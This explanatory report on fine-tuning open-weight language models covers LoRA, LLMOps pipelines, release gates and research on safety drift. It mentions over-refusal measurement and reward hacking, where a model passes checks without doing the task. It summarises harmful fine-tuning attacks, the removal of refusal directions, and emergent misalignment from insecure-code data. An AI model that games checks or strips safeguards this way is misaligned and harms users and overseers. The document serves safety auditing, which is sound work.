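# Fine-tuning and safety alignment of open language models as a repeatable pipeline

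## Open models, fine-tuning and the operations pipeline

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Organisations often fine-tune such models, which means training them further on their own material, before putting them into service. They usually have to repeat this work because new data arrive, the task changes, or the developer releases a better model. Teams that expect this build a pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of steps with recorded inputs and a test before each release. The test should cover safety because developers commonly train their models to decline dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when nobody intends it.

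Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on the company's machines, and users reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the company can screen what people ask and shut down accounts. A downloaded model has no such filter and nobody can revoke it, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review. Whoever runs the copy therefore has to supply the controls.

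"Open-weight" also means less than "open source". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) applies the term to any language model whose weights are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, regardless of its licence or how little its developer has disclosed. Fully open models also come with their training data and code. Without those, everyone downstream inherits the developer's decisions as defaults and may be unable to audit or secure the system fully, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. For safety work, the missing data is often the set of examples that taught the model to refuse.

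### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting pretrained model only continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in its training data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model to follow instructions. The developer collects prompts paired with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more likely. Developers can teach refusal the same way, for example by pairing a request for help with a poison with an answer that declines.

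For many prompts, it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers labelled this way. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it discourages large departures from the model's earlier behaviour by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, without example answers. A reward function scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring ones more likely. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists human preferences, AI evaluators and checkable outcomes as sources of the score. A program can verify a checkable outcome, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Such rewards are easy to produce and consistent, but they cover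 only what the program checks, and a model can learn to pass the tests without doing the task.

The resulting instruction-tuned, safety-trained model is the starting point for further fine-tuning and the reference for later safety comparisons.

### What counts as safety behaviour

Three rates measure the behaviour a fine-tuning team wants to keep. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts the model declines. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests it fulfils. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests it declines because they resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

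The refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, declines 180, fulfils 12 and gives a garbled or evasive reply to the other 8. Its refusal rate is 90% and its harmful compliance rate is 6%. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. If the model declines 20 out of 200 of these, its over-refusal rate is 10%. A team has to read the rates together, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of 0% but be useless.

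All three rates depend on the prompts in the set. A low harmful compliance rate on single English questions is weak evidence about how the model behaves in long conversations, in other languages, or with users who disguise their requests. The rates also count a vague insult the same as a working recipe for a toxin, unless someone grades severity separately. They don't cover false statements, bias, leaks of personal data, or harmful actions by a model that can use software tools. Teams often use a second model, called a judge model, to label each answer as a refusal or compliance, and its mistakes make the rates less accurate.

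### Why organisations fine-tune, and how they do it cheaply

A team can adapt a model without changing its weights, by writing better instructions or supplying documents with each question. Fine-tuning makes sense when the desired behaviour is hard to put into instructions, or when a small model must do one job well at low cost. Hugging Face (2026) observes that fine-tuning often quickly narrows the gap between small systems and the strongest ones, and that open weights let public institutions train on local data under their own national law.

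Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, which is a large table of numbers, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses W + BA, usually with BA multiplied by a fixed scaling factor.

Take a W of four rows and four columns, so 16 weights. Let B be the column (1, 2, 0, −1) and A the row (3, 0, 1, 0). Their product is:

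```
 3   0   1   0
 6   0   2   0
 0   0   0   0
-3   0  -1   0
```

Every row is a multiple of A, which is what "rank one" means. The update has 16 entries, but training had to find only 8 numbers. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

A LoRA adapter is the set of trained pairs, B and A, for all the matrices the team chose to adapt. It is a small file that works only with the model it was trained on. An adapter with few parameters can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because the product BA can alter every entry of W.

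### How widely organisations use open models

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 mainstream open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of those downloads and for 69% of the new fine-tunes and adapters in February. About three quarters of all downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

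Other counts differ widely. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, over three times what Lambert and Brand found for Qwen's whole history up to March. The same article cites Alibaba's claim that developers have built more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day. Part of the problem is that any request for a model file counts as a download. Automated test systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one download. The figures are better evidence of which models developers build on than of how many people use them.

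SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Only 51% of the open-model users ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The production share for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. Developers named deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure as obstacles, and seldom model quality. Mozilla, which commissioned the survey, puts open models at roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, drawing on the same Mozilla report, puts their share at 20% of the text processed.

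### From MLOps to LLMOps

LLMOps addresses the obstacles that developers named. It comprises the practices and tools for building, versioning, testing, deploying and monitoring large language models as a repeatable operation. It descends from DevOps, which automated the path from a code change to a running program. DevOps could treat the code as the full description of the system, but a machine learning system also depends on data and trained models, so machine learning operations, or MLOps, extended DevOps practices to them.

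Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, formally defines a version of a system as a configuration c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), made up of the code, the data snapshot, the definitions of any data transformations, the model weights, the prompts and the computing environment. The system's observable behaviour, B(c), is a function of the whole configuration. A team that stores the weights but loses the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) can no longer reproduce what its users saw.

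LLMOps follows the same overall process as MLOps, but the work at each step differs. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) contrasts MLOps teams, which often train a model from scratch on large volumes of labelled data, with LLMOps teams, which adapt an existing model with a small, high-quality dataset. Often an LLMOps team changes only the prompt or the documents supplied to the model. Testing is harder than in MLOps because free text rarely has one right answer, so teams use benchmark suites and models that grade the output.

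For safety, the behaviour a fine-tuned model inherits from its starting model matters most. A bank that trains a fraud detector from scratch tests for the behaviour it asked for, but one that fine-tunes a language model also receives thousands of behaviours it never specified, including refusals, and will notice the loss of one only if it tests for it. Standard accounts of LLMOps offer little guidance on this. Red Hat's *What is LLMOps?*, a typical vendor guide, places the safety check in a review after fine-tuning and does not mention comparing the result with the starting model. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) criticise existing definitions for merging fine-tuning with alignment, their term for preference training toward human wishes and safety limits. They separate the two because the people who write example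 answers can corrupt fine-tuning, while those who rank answers or train the reward model can corrupt alignment.

### One version's path through the pipeline

Suppose an insurer wants a model that answers questions about claims. It gathers 20,000 past questions with good answers, removes personal details and duplicates, sets some aside for testing and freezes the rest as a numbered snapshot. It picks an open-weight starting model, records the exact revision and the training settings, and trains a LoRA adapter. The run saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. The insurer stores a lineage record for each checkpoint that links it to the data, code, settings and parent model that produced it.

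The most promising checkpoint becomes a candidate. The insurer runs the same test prompts on the candidate and the starting model, under the same settings. Any change in measured safety behaviour relative to the starting model is safety drift, and a change for the worse is a safety regression. For example, accuracy on claims questions might rise from 71% to 88% while harmful compliance rises from 3% to 9%, which is a safety regression. A release gate is the rule for deciding from such results whether to release a candidate, and here it blocks the release. Because a gate uses a finite sample of prompts, Alenezi treats a pass as a judgement with a known chance of error.

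A survey by Zhang and colleagues compared the operational tasks supported by 14 frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models. All 14 support running the updates, five support accepting or rejecting a version, and none supports risk auditing, the survey's term for finding harmful changes that don't show up in capability scores.

After a second attempt with different data, a candidate passes. It enters the model registry, a catalogue that holds each version with its lineage, test results and current status. Deployment can start with a shadow phase, in which the new model runs beside the current one without affecting what users receive (*AI Application Operations*, 2026). A canary release then sends a small part of real traffic to the new version. An exercise in Arabov's *Natural Language Processing* (2026) starts at 10% and monitors the release for ten minutes. It then raises the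 share in steps to 100%, provided that response time stays within 120% of the old version's, errors stay within 105%, and quality on a validation sample falls by no more than two percentage points. None of these conditions concerns safety, so an insurer that copied them unchanged would promote a fast, accurate model even if it had stopped refusing requests it should refuse.

The insurer monitors the model for as long as it is in service, tracking speed, errors and changes in what people ask. It may also add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers. Performance can decline even if nobody changes the system, because users start asking questions that the tests didn't cover. When something goes wrong, the quickest remedy is to roll back to an earlier approved version, which works only if the registry still holds that version along with its prompt and settings.

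### Who can see and change what

The insurer in this example did its own fine-tuning, but many organisations deploy a model that someone else has fine-tuned, and the work is then split among three operators. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) divides security analysis in a similar way, with separate use cases for foundation models, fine-tuning and integrated applications.

| Operator | Can see | Can change | Usually cannot see or control |
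|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, who trains and publishes the model | Training data, safety examples, all checkpoints, internal tests | Everything up to publication, including the licence | What others do with their copies |
| Fine-tuning team | The published weights and documentation, its own data and test results | The weights or adapter, and which checkpoint to release | The developer's safety examples, unless the model is fully open |
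| Deploying team, using someone else's fine-tune | The fine-tuned weights, whatever description came with them, its own traffic | Prompts, guard models, user access, the choice of version | The fine-tuning data, and often whether anyone tested for safety |

The deploying team has the most immediate responsibility for a model but the least information about it. A tag on Hugging Face can name a fine-tune's parent model, but it doesn't show what data was used in the fine-tuning. By Hugging Face's own count, about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, so many models have few users who could report a fault. The chain may also include a fourth party, the individuals and small groups who quantize models (compress them to run on cheaper hardware) and republish them. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model can appear benign at full precision and behave differently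 once quantized, so testing the original is not enough to show that the quantized copy is safe.

Regulators face a similar imbalance. Batzolis and colleagues mapped two major governance frameworks and the EU AI Act onto the stages of a model's life. They found that documentation, logging and reporting duties cluster around distribution and deployment, while developers choose data and safety training earlier, at the stages outsiders see least. They analyzed the texts and did not measure what companies do.

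When records are missing, open weights can let the deploying team measure safety drift itself. If the parent model is still available, the team can download it, run it and the fine-tune on the same prompts, and compare their responses.

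## How ordinary fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

Training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Training lasted one epoch, or a single pass through the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

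After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised it from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the topics where safety was weaker. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful questions with harmful answers raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20.

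Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the harmless-data experiment on two newer open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Harmfulness rose substantially in both models with both datasets. But GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service, and they inferred that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service.

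### How much refusal a model loses

Current measurements range from no loss of refusals to the loss of most of them. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used SafeTune, the software library they present in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, to fine-tune four models on harmless data from up to five domains, giving 16 model-domain pairs. Every run trained a LoRA adapter for one epoch with the same settings. The table shows the change in refusal rate from the starting model, in percentage points, averaged over seven sets of harmful prompts.

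| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Refusals of harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16 runs, and the median drop was about 25 percentage points. Maths data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, while the general instructions in Dolly lowered it by at least 26.4. The kind of data therefore helps predict the drop, but it helps very little for code. The same code data lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, but Qwen3-4B's by only 0.3 points.

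Each figure comes from a single run, and Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can noticeably shift the result. Longer training, other adapter sizes or updates to every weight might also change the pattern. The team also has a commercial interest, since it developed SafeTune at Lexsi Labs, which offers paid licences for commercial use.

When a fine-tuned model stops refusing a harmful request, it sometimes gives an evasive reply rather than harmful help. In a separate medical test, Seth and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The model only repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements.

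General safety tests can also miss a loss of safety in the area where a model will be used. The same team fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals of generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The lending test probably used about 24 prompts, because all its percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so refusals probably fell from two to none.

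Customer messages are closer to what many companies train on. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support cut the average share of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal data. The insurer in the earlier example would therefore have a safety reason as well as a privacy reason to remove personal details before training.

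### Public fine-tunes, including some that became safer

Published models follow many different recipes, often undocumented. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) compared 12 public models, each with the instruction-tuned model of its family, using 15 benchmarks and a majority vote of three judge models. They converted all results to scores on which higher is better. In the table, a minus means that the model did worse than the instruction-tuned reference, so a minus under over-refusal means that it declined more harmless requests.

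| Public model | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (pretrained only) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
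| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Of the 12 models, three handled harmful requests more safely than their reference and six did better on cyber misuse, but all 12 lost general ability. Some of these safety gains came from indiscriminate refusal. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a function-calling model, gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on over-refusal. Vikhr-Instruct improved on both harmful requests and cyber misuse with almost no extra over-refusal, so a model can become safer without refusing indiscriminately.

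Han and Takahashi include the pretrained Llama in their averages for fine-tunes, although it comes from before the instruct stage. Without it, the average loss in the Llama family shrinks from 4.9 to 3.1 points on harmful requests, and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyber misuse. The maker of the Abliterated model set out to remove refusals, yet the model lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, so either the removal largely failed or the scale barely registers it. The auditors also favoured well-documented models and deliberately included unsafe ones, so we can't estimate from the table what share of public fine-tunes have lost safety behaviour.

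Results for medical models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared each medical model with the model it came from and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 100 models that include widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes as well as controlled adaptations of open models. The changes in measured safety were large, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. A team that ran only one benchmark could therefore have been wrong about whether a model had become more or less safe.

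### Why benchmarks disagree

A checkpoint's refusal rate can differ widely between two sets of harmful prompts, and averaging the two rates hides the difference. Seth and colleagues found that after medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

Measured harmfulness also depends on when in training a model is tested. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models for five epochs on each of five datasets and tested every checkpoint. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their original level of harmfulness, while task accuracy was usually highest at the end. A study that stops after one epoch, as the SafeTune experiments did, may therefore test a model when it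 is close to its most harmful. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, however, harmfulness kept rising or stayed at the higher level.

Some of the harm measured after fine-tuning comes from errors by the judge model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the classifier they used as a judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which Llama Guard misclassified as a loss of safety. Even on Alpaca, where answers are ordinary prose, Llama Guard's labels did not match those of a second judge trained to separate compliance from refusal.

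### The language of the training data

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) changed the language of the training data but not its content. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each version. Repeated runs, other settings and the six original models brought the total to 357 models. They tested these in English and in the language of training on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics.

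Gemma-3-4B trained on Portuguese fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The version trained on English barely changed when tested in English, so a team that trained and tested only in English would have seen no sign of the problem. After training on Hindi, Gemma-3-1B went from fulfilling 30.2% of harmful English requests to 76.8%. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on Hindi, the rate fell from 83.2% to 36.5%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests that fine-tuning damaged it more generally.

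These figures come from a setting that changes the model strongly. With a gentler setting, the Hindi-trained Gemma-3-1B reached 44.8%, still well above its starting rate. The Irish results are harder to interpret because native speakers judged 17% of the sampled translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

Safety did not change consistently with scores on a general knowledge test. Some models complied with more harmful requests as their knowledge scores rose, and others did so as their scores fell. A fine-tuned model that still does well on such a test may have stopped refusing many harmful requests.

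### Proposed causes

Qi and colleagues suggested two broad explanations: the model forgets its safety training, or training for helpfulness conflicts with it. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms, but none explains the whole pattern.

**Safety training acts mainly on the first tokens.** A model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, based on the tokens before it. A refusal is usually clear from its opening words, such as "I can't help with that". If safety training mostly makes such openings more likely, it has little effect on an answer that has already started differently. Ordinary fine-tuning examples go straight to the task, so they could make compliant openings more likely even for harmful requests. Han and Takahashi include this account, known as shallow alignment, in their review of explanations.

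An experiment by Qi and colleagues fits this account. They wrote ten examples with no toxic content, in which the model called itself an absolutely obedient agent and began its answers by agreeing. Fine-tuning on these for ten epochs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. But the examples taught obedience as well as an opening phrase, and the test prompts used the new identity, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first tokens. The account also doesn't explain by itself why one model lost 64.5 points and another only 0.3 after training on the same code data.

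**A few directions carry refusal.** Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can estimate a safety direction, v, by subtracting averages:

```
v = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts
```

If the vector v has length one, replacing the representation h with h − (h·v)v removes the part of h that lies along v. In a small demonstration by Seth and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B refused all four harmful prompts before this change and none after it. They also cite evidence that safety behaviour depends on a low-rank part of the weights, or a small number of directions, that training on an unrelated task can overwrite.

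Ordinary fine-tuning may not reduce safety by changing a model's refusal direction, even though removing that direction can abolish refusal. If it did, the models whose direction moved furthest should have lost the most safety. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of fine-tunes and their references by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in the Llama-3.2-1B family and was only weakly associated with degradation. Sushi-Coder and DynaGuard kept almost the same direction but still got much worse. This test is indirect because its measure of degradation averaged safety with over-refusal and general ability.

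Hawkins and colleagues found that the relationship between shifts in the safety direction and harmful compliance differed between models. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance. English training produced the largest shift in five of the six models but often left compliance closest to its original level. The size of the shift is therefore a poor warning sign of increased harmful compliance.

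**Safety and capability share the same directions.** Some methods for preserving safety assume that the two can be separated. They split a weight update ΔW into two parts:

```
ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW
```

Here P projects the update onto the supposed safety directions and I leaves it unchanged. If PΔW contained all the damage and nothing useful, a team could discard it and keep the rest. But Seth and colleagues cite *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which found that safety and capability updates are not linearly separable. A projection strong enough to remove the damage may therefore also remove some of what the model learned about its task. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge scores don't track safety, since two behaviours can depend on the same weights without changing together.

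In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed that fine-tuning weakens safety training more easily when the safety examples are similar to the task data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the team built its own safety-trained models from the pretrained Llama-2-7B. The team selected the 5,000 examples most similar to the task data and the 5,000 least similar from a pool of about 7,800 safety examples, safety-trained separate models on each set, and then fine-tuned them on the task.

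After training on Alpaca, harmfulness was 44.7% with the similar safety examples and 39.7% with the dissimilar ones. On SAMSum, a set of chat summaries, it was 39.0% and 35.7%. The experiment's design weakened this contrast, because two sets of 5,000 drawn from that pool must share more than 2,000 examples. With sets of 1,000, which avoid the overlap, the dissimilar examples again did better, by 3.0 points on Alpaca and 7.3 on SAMSum. On Alpaca, a random set did worse than both, although it should have fallen in between. Using the whole pool reduced harmfulness to 32.3% on Alpaca and 29.7% on SAMSum, a larger improvement than most of the differences due to similarity.

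The format of the task data had a much bigger effect. Hsiung and colleagues took the model that had received the full safety pool and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, all in list format. Its harmfulness rose from 3.3% to 69.7%, slightly above the 64.0% reached after training on 100 openly harmful examples. They suggest that a model overfits when its training examples are so similar. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that also found lists damaging, along with mathematical formats. But maths caused the smallest safety losses in the SafeTune experiments, so data format does not reliably predict the damage either.

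**The answers are new to the model.** Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning damages safety regardless of content. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It ended up far less harmful than when it was trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, harmfulness fell below the starting level after one epoch, then rose slightly above it.

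This is good evidence that LoRA and the other mechanics of training are not enough to destroy refusals. It says less about which property of new answers is responsible. Training moves the weights along the gradient of log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer y. Averaged over answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, that gradient is zero at the start of training:

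```
Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0
```

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Training a model on its own answers therefore pushes its weights little in any direction. The original answers push the weights further, and they also differ from the model's own in content, tone, length and format. The experiment changed all of these together, and it used only one model, with a billion parameters.

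### Emergent misalignment

The explanations above concern harmless data that make a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour that follows training on narrow, bad data. Fraser and colleagues credit Betley and colleagues with introducing the term in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned a model to produce insecure code and found that it became misaligned on a range of queries unrelated to programming. One interpretation is that training shifts the model towards a general character that would write such code, because such a character fits the examples as well as a narrow coding habit does.

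Refusal tests can miss misalignment because they use only harmful requests, while a misaligned model may give harmful answers to harmless ones. Detecting it requires open-ended, harmless questions, so *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* tests its booking-support models on a set of philosophical questions from Betley and colleagues' work.

Harmful training data do not always cause a large change. In the NICT audit, a Qwen model fine-tuned on such data (hh_harmful) lost only 2.7 points on harmful requests and over-refused much more often. The audit did not test for emergent misalignment, and a small loss of refusals doesn't rule it out.

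A team can end up with such data without intending harm. A company that trains a coding assistant on its own old software could include many security flaws, which a filter for toxic language would miss. Filters can also miss subtler problems in ordinary prose. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged their ten examples of obedience.

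## Fixing the inputs and the recipe so that a run can be repeated

When a new version of a model refuses fewer harmful requests than the last one, the team has to find out what changed between the two runs. It can do this only if it pinned the inputs to each run, meaning it recorded their exact versions and kept copies. The inputs include the starting model, the data, the chat template, the code, the random seed and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights).

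A hash is a safer way to identify a model file than a name or version label, because the owner of a repository can replace its files without changing its name. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A team that stores the hash of each weight file can check later that it still has the same starting model. The team also needs to keep the files, because it can't rebuild them from their hashes and the publisher may delete the originals.

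### Small settings that change the result

A chat template is the pattern of markers that turns a conversation into the single stream of text a model reads. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the same data with each of five templates, and its average benchmark score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0. Even the treatment of one line break made a small difference. A team that trains with one template and serves the model with another may see a larger change, because the model was not trained on the second format.

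The random seed determines choices such as the order of the examples. The average score of Lambert and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five seeds, while that of their 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three. Fixing the seed lets a team repeat a run, but the team must also try other seeds to learn whether the result was typical.

The training code can also change how much each example counts. Training computes a loss for every token of an answer and then averages these losses. The loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Suppose a batch contains a refusal of 10 tokens and a claims answer of 190. If the code averages over all 200 tokens, the refusal gets 5% of the weight. If it averages within each answer first, the refusal gets 50%. Lambert and colleagues found that Transformers, a widely used library, averaged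 the first way when it processed a batch at once and the second way when it split the batch into pieces to save memory. A team could therefore change the influence of its refusal examples just by moving to a machine with a different amount of memory. Lambert and colleagues avoided the problem by summing the losses and adjusting the learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 reinforcement learning frameworks and found that 13 have a mechanism for managing the run configuration, but only one has one for the training data and none has one for the base model. A team using these frameworks has to keep its own records of whatever they don't manage.

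Even a run with all its inputs and settings fixed may not reproduce the same weights. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Reinforcement learning also adds variation when the model generates answers and trains at the same time, because some answers then come from an older version of the model. Lambert and colleagues made their runs more repeatable by always training on the second most recent batch of answers. A realistic goal is for test results to match within the variation the team has measured between runs.

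### A sample lineage record

The record below is for an invented run, the insurer's second attempt at its claims assistant after the release gate blocked the first. Real hashes are much longer.

| Field | Recorded value | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Run and checkpoint | claims-014, step 564 of 846 | Which of the saved checkpoints did we release? |
| Adapter file | hash 9c41… | Is the file in service the one we tested? |
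| Starting model | repository name, revision 5f2e…, hash of every weight file | What should we compare the candidate with? |
| Tokenizer and chat template | hash b07d… | Does the live service format conversations as training did? |
| Task data | claims-qa version 2, 17,148 examples, hash 31aa… | Did the model learn this error from our data? |
| Safety data | refusals version 1, 900 examples, hash e6c8… | Did the refusal examples change between versions? |
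| Source of answers | claims staff, 2023–2025; refusals written by a named model and edited | Whose habits or mistakes could the model have copied? |
| Screening | filter versions and settings, list of removed examples | Could a filter have missed this name or removed useful refusals? |
| Code and environment | commit 7d90…, hash of the software image, type and number of processors | Did a library update or new machine alter the result? |
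| Hyperparameters | LoRA rank 16, learning rate 0.0001, batches of 64, three epochs, loss averaged over tokens | Which setting differs from the last good run? |
| Random seed | 7 | Can we repeat the run, and does another seed agree? |
| Tests | prompt sets, judge model and system prompt with their hashes, every answer | What did we know when we decided? |
| Decision | approved or blocked, by whom, date, reason | Who accepted the remaining risk? |

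The pipeline should write the record automatically, because people forget settings they changed by hand. The insurer also needs an index of which customers' messages are in each data snapshot, so that if a customer asks it to delete their data, it can find every model trained on that data.

### The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes

Few developers publish enough to fill in such a record for the whole path from pretrained model to assistant. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, comes closest with two families of models. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, and Lambert and colleagues published the data, code and checkpoints for everything after that point. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the pretraining data and training logs for Olmo 3 as well, so a team that fine-tunes Olmo 3 can inspect and reuse the examples that trained it to refuse.

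Both families go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives the data for the smaller general-purpose model in each.

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers, 11.8% from safety sets | 2,152,112 prompts with answers, 5.1% from safety sets |
| DPO | 271,409 answer pairs, some on safety prompts | 259,922 answer pairs, 10.3% on safety prompts |
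| Reinforcement learning | 29,946 maths problems and instructions that a program can check | 171,950 maths, coding, instruction and chat prompts, with no dedicated safety set |

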